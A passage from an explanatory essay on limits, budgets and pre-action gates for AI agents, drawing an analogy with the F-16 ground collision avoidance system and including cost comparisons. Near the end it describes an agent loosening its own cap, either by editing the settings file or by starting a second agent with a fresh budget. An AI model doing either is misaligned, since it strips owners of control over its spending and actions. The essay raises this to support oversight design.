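The developer writing the progress rule for the program with 40 failing tests had to choose between a limit of 10 turns and one of 15. A layered rule can use both. After 10 turns without a new best result, the harness shows the agent its record and requires a different approach. After 15, it ends the work. Under this rule, nine of the 50 replayed runs receive an unnecessary message, but only two end too soon.

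Gao and Peng's cheapest setting for coding agents was also layered, with a low first limit and one extension. The number of extensions has to be fixed in advance too. Suppose an owner raises a $30 cap by $2 whenever the agent runs short. Each time, the run seems to be only $2 from success, like the car part that was just below its minimum. After ten extensions the run has cost $50, although nobody decided to spend that much.

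An early check can't replace the last limit. The harness has to enforce that limit because weaker models in the search experiment made poor use of a running count of their failures.

### Software that takes over at the last moment

The US Air Force has a late gate of this kind in its F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings alone can't prevent all of these crashes, because some pilots have passed out from the force of a turn or no longer know which way is up.

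The software repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the documentation for an open-source version, ranks the three design requirements:

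1. *Do no harm.* If the software can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground.
2. *Do not interfere.* The software does nothing unless a collision is imminent.
3. *Avoid ground collisions.* The purpose of the system comes last.

The second requirement ranks above the third because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. The FAA-sponsored study *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) found that pilots of small private aircraft often ignore or disable ground warnings that raise too many false alarms, and concluded that the software should wait as long as it safely can.

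How long it can wait depends on how sharply the aircraft can climb. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and speed v, and pulls up at a constant n times the force of gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is roughly

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres a second (about 490 knots) and 30 degrees, a 5 g pull-up takes about 700 ft. At 2 g it takes about 2,600 ft. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots on civil aircraft generally command less than 2 g. Leaving out the roll and any safety margin, the fighter's software can therefore wait until less than two seconds before impact, while the gentler pull-up has to begin more than six seconds before. A pilot may still be planning to pull up at that point, so a system with a weaker escape will interrupt more pilots who were in no danger.

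Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, found the fighter's single recovery manoeuvre unsuitable for transport aircraft and bombers, and proposed adding turns around high ground. Aviation Today (2018) reported that Boeing and Airbus had no plans to fit such a system to airliners in the near future.

The system has a good record in fighters. Before the Air Force adopted it, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The totals probably differ because they come from different dates.

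Counting a save means deciding what the pilot would have done without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that for the F-22, a different fighter, Lockheed Martin accepts one save and the Air Force Safety Center counts three. The clearest case is a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn and came to while the aircraft was already recovering. The VAIL Project also claims that no F-16 with the system has crashed in this way, but its developers are promoting the same technology, so this needs an independent check.

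### What carries over to agents

False stops lead agents' owners, like pilots, to abandon a rule. Suppose a strict rule would stop 95 of every 100 harmful actions, but 40 per cent of owners switch it off because it interrupts ordinary work. It then stops only 57 of every 100. A narrower rule that triggers later and catches 80, but that only 5 per cent of owners switch off, stops 76. These figures are invented, but experienced users of Claude Code do often let it run without approvals.

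An agent's ability to undo its work corresponds to an aircraft's ability to climb sharply. If the agent works inside a database transaction, the harness can cancel everything at once, so the gate can come just before the changes take effect. If the harness can only restore a backup, each further change makes the work harder to undo, so the gate has to come earlier. Better ways of undoing work therefore reduce false stops, because they let the harness wait for more evidence.

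Developers should be careful with the first requirement. Auto GCAS does nothing when its data are doubtful, while the harness in the migration example treats a missing reading as a failed check and does not start. Each is right for its situation, because a wrong pull-up can kill a pilot who was flying safely, but delaying a deletion for an hour usually does no harm. So when a reading is missing, the harness should do whatever is safe without it, which means waiting before an irreversible action and carrying on in a stage that must run to its end.

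The biggest difference is that Auto GCAS guards against a single danger, which software can calculate from a map and the laws of motion. An agent can do harm in many ways, and nobody can predict most of them with that kind of calculation. An agent's gate therefore usually has to check named actions, such as payments and deletions, and it gives no protection against harmful actions the developer did not name.

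### What settles it for a given task

A developer can compare a fixed limit with an agent's judgement by adding up the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a share b of runs will cause harm H unless something stops them. If a method misses a share m of those runs and wrongly stops a share f of the good ones, and each false stop costs S, its mistakes cost on average

b × m × H + (1 − b) × f × S per run.

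Take b = 10 per cent and S = $20. The fixed limit misses 5 per cent of the bad runs and stops 10 per cent of the good ones. The agent's judgement misses 40 per cent of the bad runs and stops 2 per cent of the good ones.

| Harm from a bad run | Fixed limit | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.90 | $1.16 |
| $500 | $4.30 | $20.36 |

Judgement is cheaper if the harm is below about $41, and the limit is cheaper above that. These error rates are invented too, and a developer would have to measure them by replaying old runs. The comparison depends on four properties of the task:

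| Property | Favours a fixed limit | Favours judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent sends money or deletes records | The agent edits files that version control can restore |
| Repetition | The same job runs every night, so old runs show where to put the limit | The job is new, and any threshold would be a guess |
| Quality of the agent's estimates | Nobody has checked them, or they run too high | They have matched the outcomes of similar tasks |
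| Cost of a false stop | Someone can reopen the run tomorrow with its history | Stopping loses hours of work or misses a deadline |

The agent's estimates are often the weakest of the four. In Lin and colleagues' replays, stopping on the models' verdicts reduced success only slightly, but the models gave no warning in most of the coding runs that failed. A developer who wants to use judgement should first test it on the kind of task involved.

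The properties can also conflict. A one-off investigation of a fault in a live payment system favours judgement, but a wrong change to the system could be expensive. In that case, the developer can let the agent decide how long to investigate and put a fixed gate in front of the tool that changes the system.

Developers can often change the properties that determine how strict a limit should be. Saving the state of a run means that less work is lost in a false stop, so the limit can be stricter. If the agent works on a copy of the data, its mistakes are reversible and the limit can be looser.

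### Who may change a limit, and when

Limits should be open to correction, since some will be wrong, but a limit that anybody can raise at any moment offers little protection. It makes sense to change limits between runs, when there is no unfinished work to rescue. Blajev and Curtis would similarly let airline crews agree to looser limits in the briefing before descent, under company guidelines.

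The harness should log each change to a limit with the old and new values, the reason, the approver's name and the date the change lapses. If the log shows that owners have raised the same cap in eight of the last ten runs, the cap is probably too low, and the developer should reset it based on recorded run lengths.

The agent must not be able to loosen its own limits during a run. A written instruction isn't enough if a coding agent can edit the settings file that holds its cap, or start a second agent with a new budget. The harness has to block the agent from editing that file and count the second agent's usage against the same total.

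A captain may set a minimum higher than the one on the chart, but never lower. An agent can likewise be allowed to stop early, or to ask for a check that the developer did not require, without anyone's approval.

Sometimes a change during the run is worth making, such as the extra $2 for the address migration. The developer can allow for this beforehand by naming who may grant an extension, how large and how many times. Studies of people suggest choosing someone who did not start the run. Boulding and colleagues found that a new decision maker worked slightly better than a preset rule. In Liang's first experiment, among students who had no minimum, 67 per cent of those who had launched the product wanted to continue, compared with 35 per cent of newcomers.

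That advantage nearly vanished when the newcomers knew about the minimum the product had just missed, as 69 per cent of them then continued. So the request for an extension should state the resources the remaining work needs, its chance of success and what would be lost by stopping now, but preferably not how close the agent came to the limit.

### If the models get better

The best argument against fixed limits is that they make up for poor judgement, and models' judgement is improving. In the earlier example, the agent missed 40 per cent of bad runs, and the fixed limit was worthwhile once the harm passed $41. If a better model misses only 6 per cent, the harm has to pass $1,440. If it misses less than the limit's 5 per cent, the limit is not worthwhile however great the harm, because it lets more bad runs through and also stops more good ones.

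Some of the evidence fits this. In the search experiment, the enforced rule clearly helped the smaller models but gave Claude Sonnet 5 no clear overall gain. A turn limit that suited last year's model may also cut off a newer one that can finish longer tasks.

The argument is convincing for limits on effort, such as turns without progress. It is much weaker for the check before an irreversible action, partly because it is hard to show that a model is good enough. A developer needs thousands of trials without an error before trusting an agent with deletions, and must repeat them when the model changes. Newer models in some families became worse at declining tasks they should not do, so improvement is not guaranteed.

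Good judgement also doesn't help if the harness ignores an abort command, as it did with the early Claude Opus 4.6, or if a summary leaves out the agent's limits. A more capable model may err less often, but owners are likely to trust it with larger payments and more important systems, so each error could do more harm.

Most importantly, a late gate barely slows a good agent. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) stays out of the pilot's way on nearly every flight. It is there for the few seconds when a highly trained pilot is unconscious or looking at the wrong thing. If a future model never tries to delete records without a tested backup, the gate that checks for one will never stop it, and the developer loses only the time the check takes. The developer can test the old limits against each new model's runs, loosen the effort limits that now stop mostly good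 work, and keep the backup gate unchanged.
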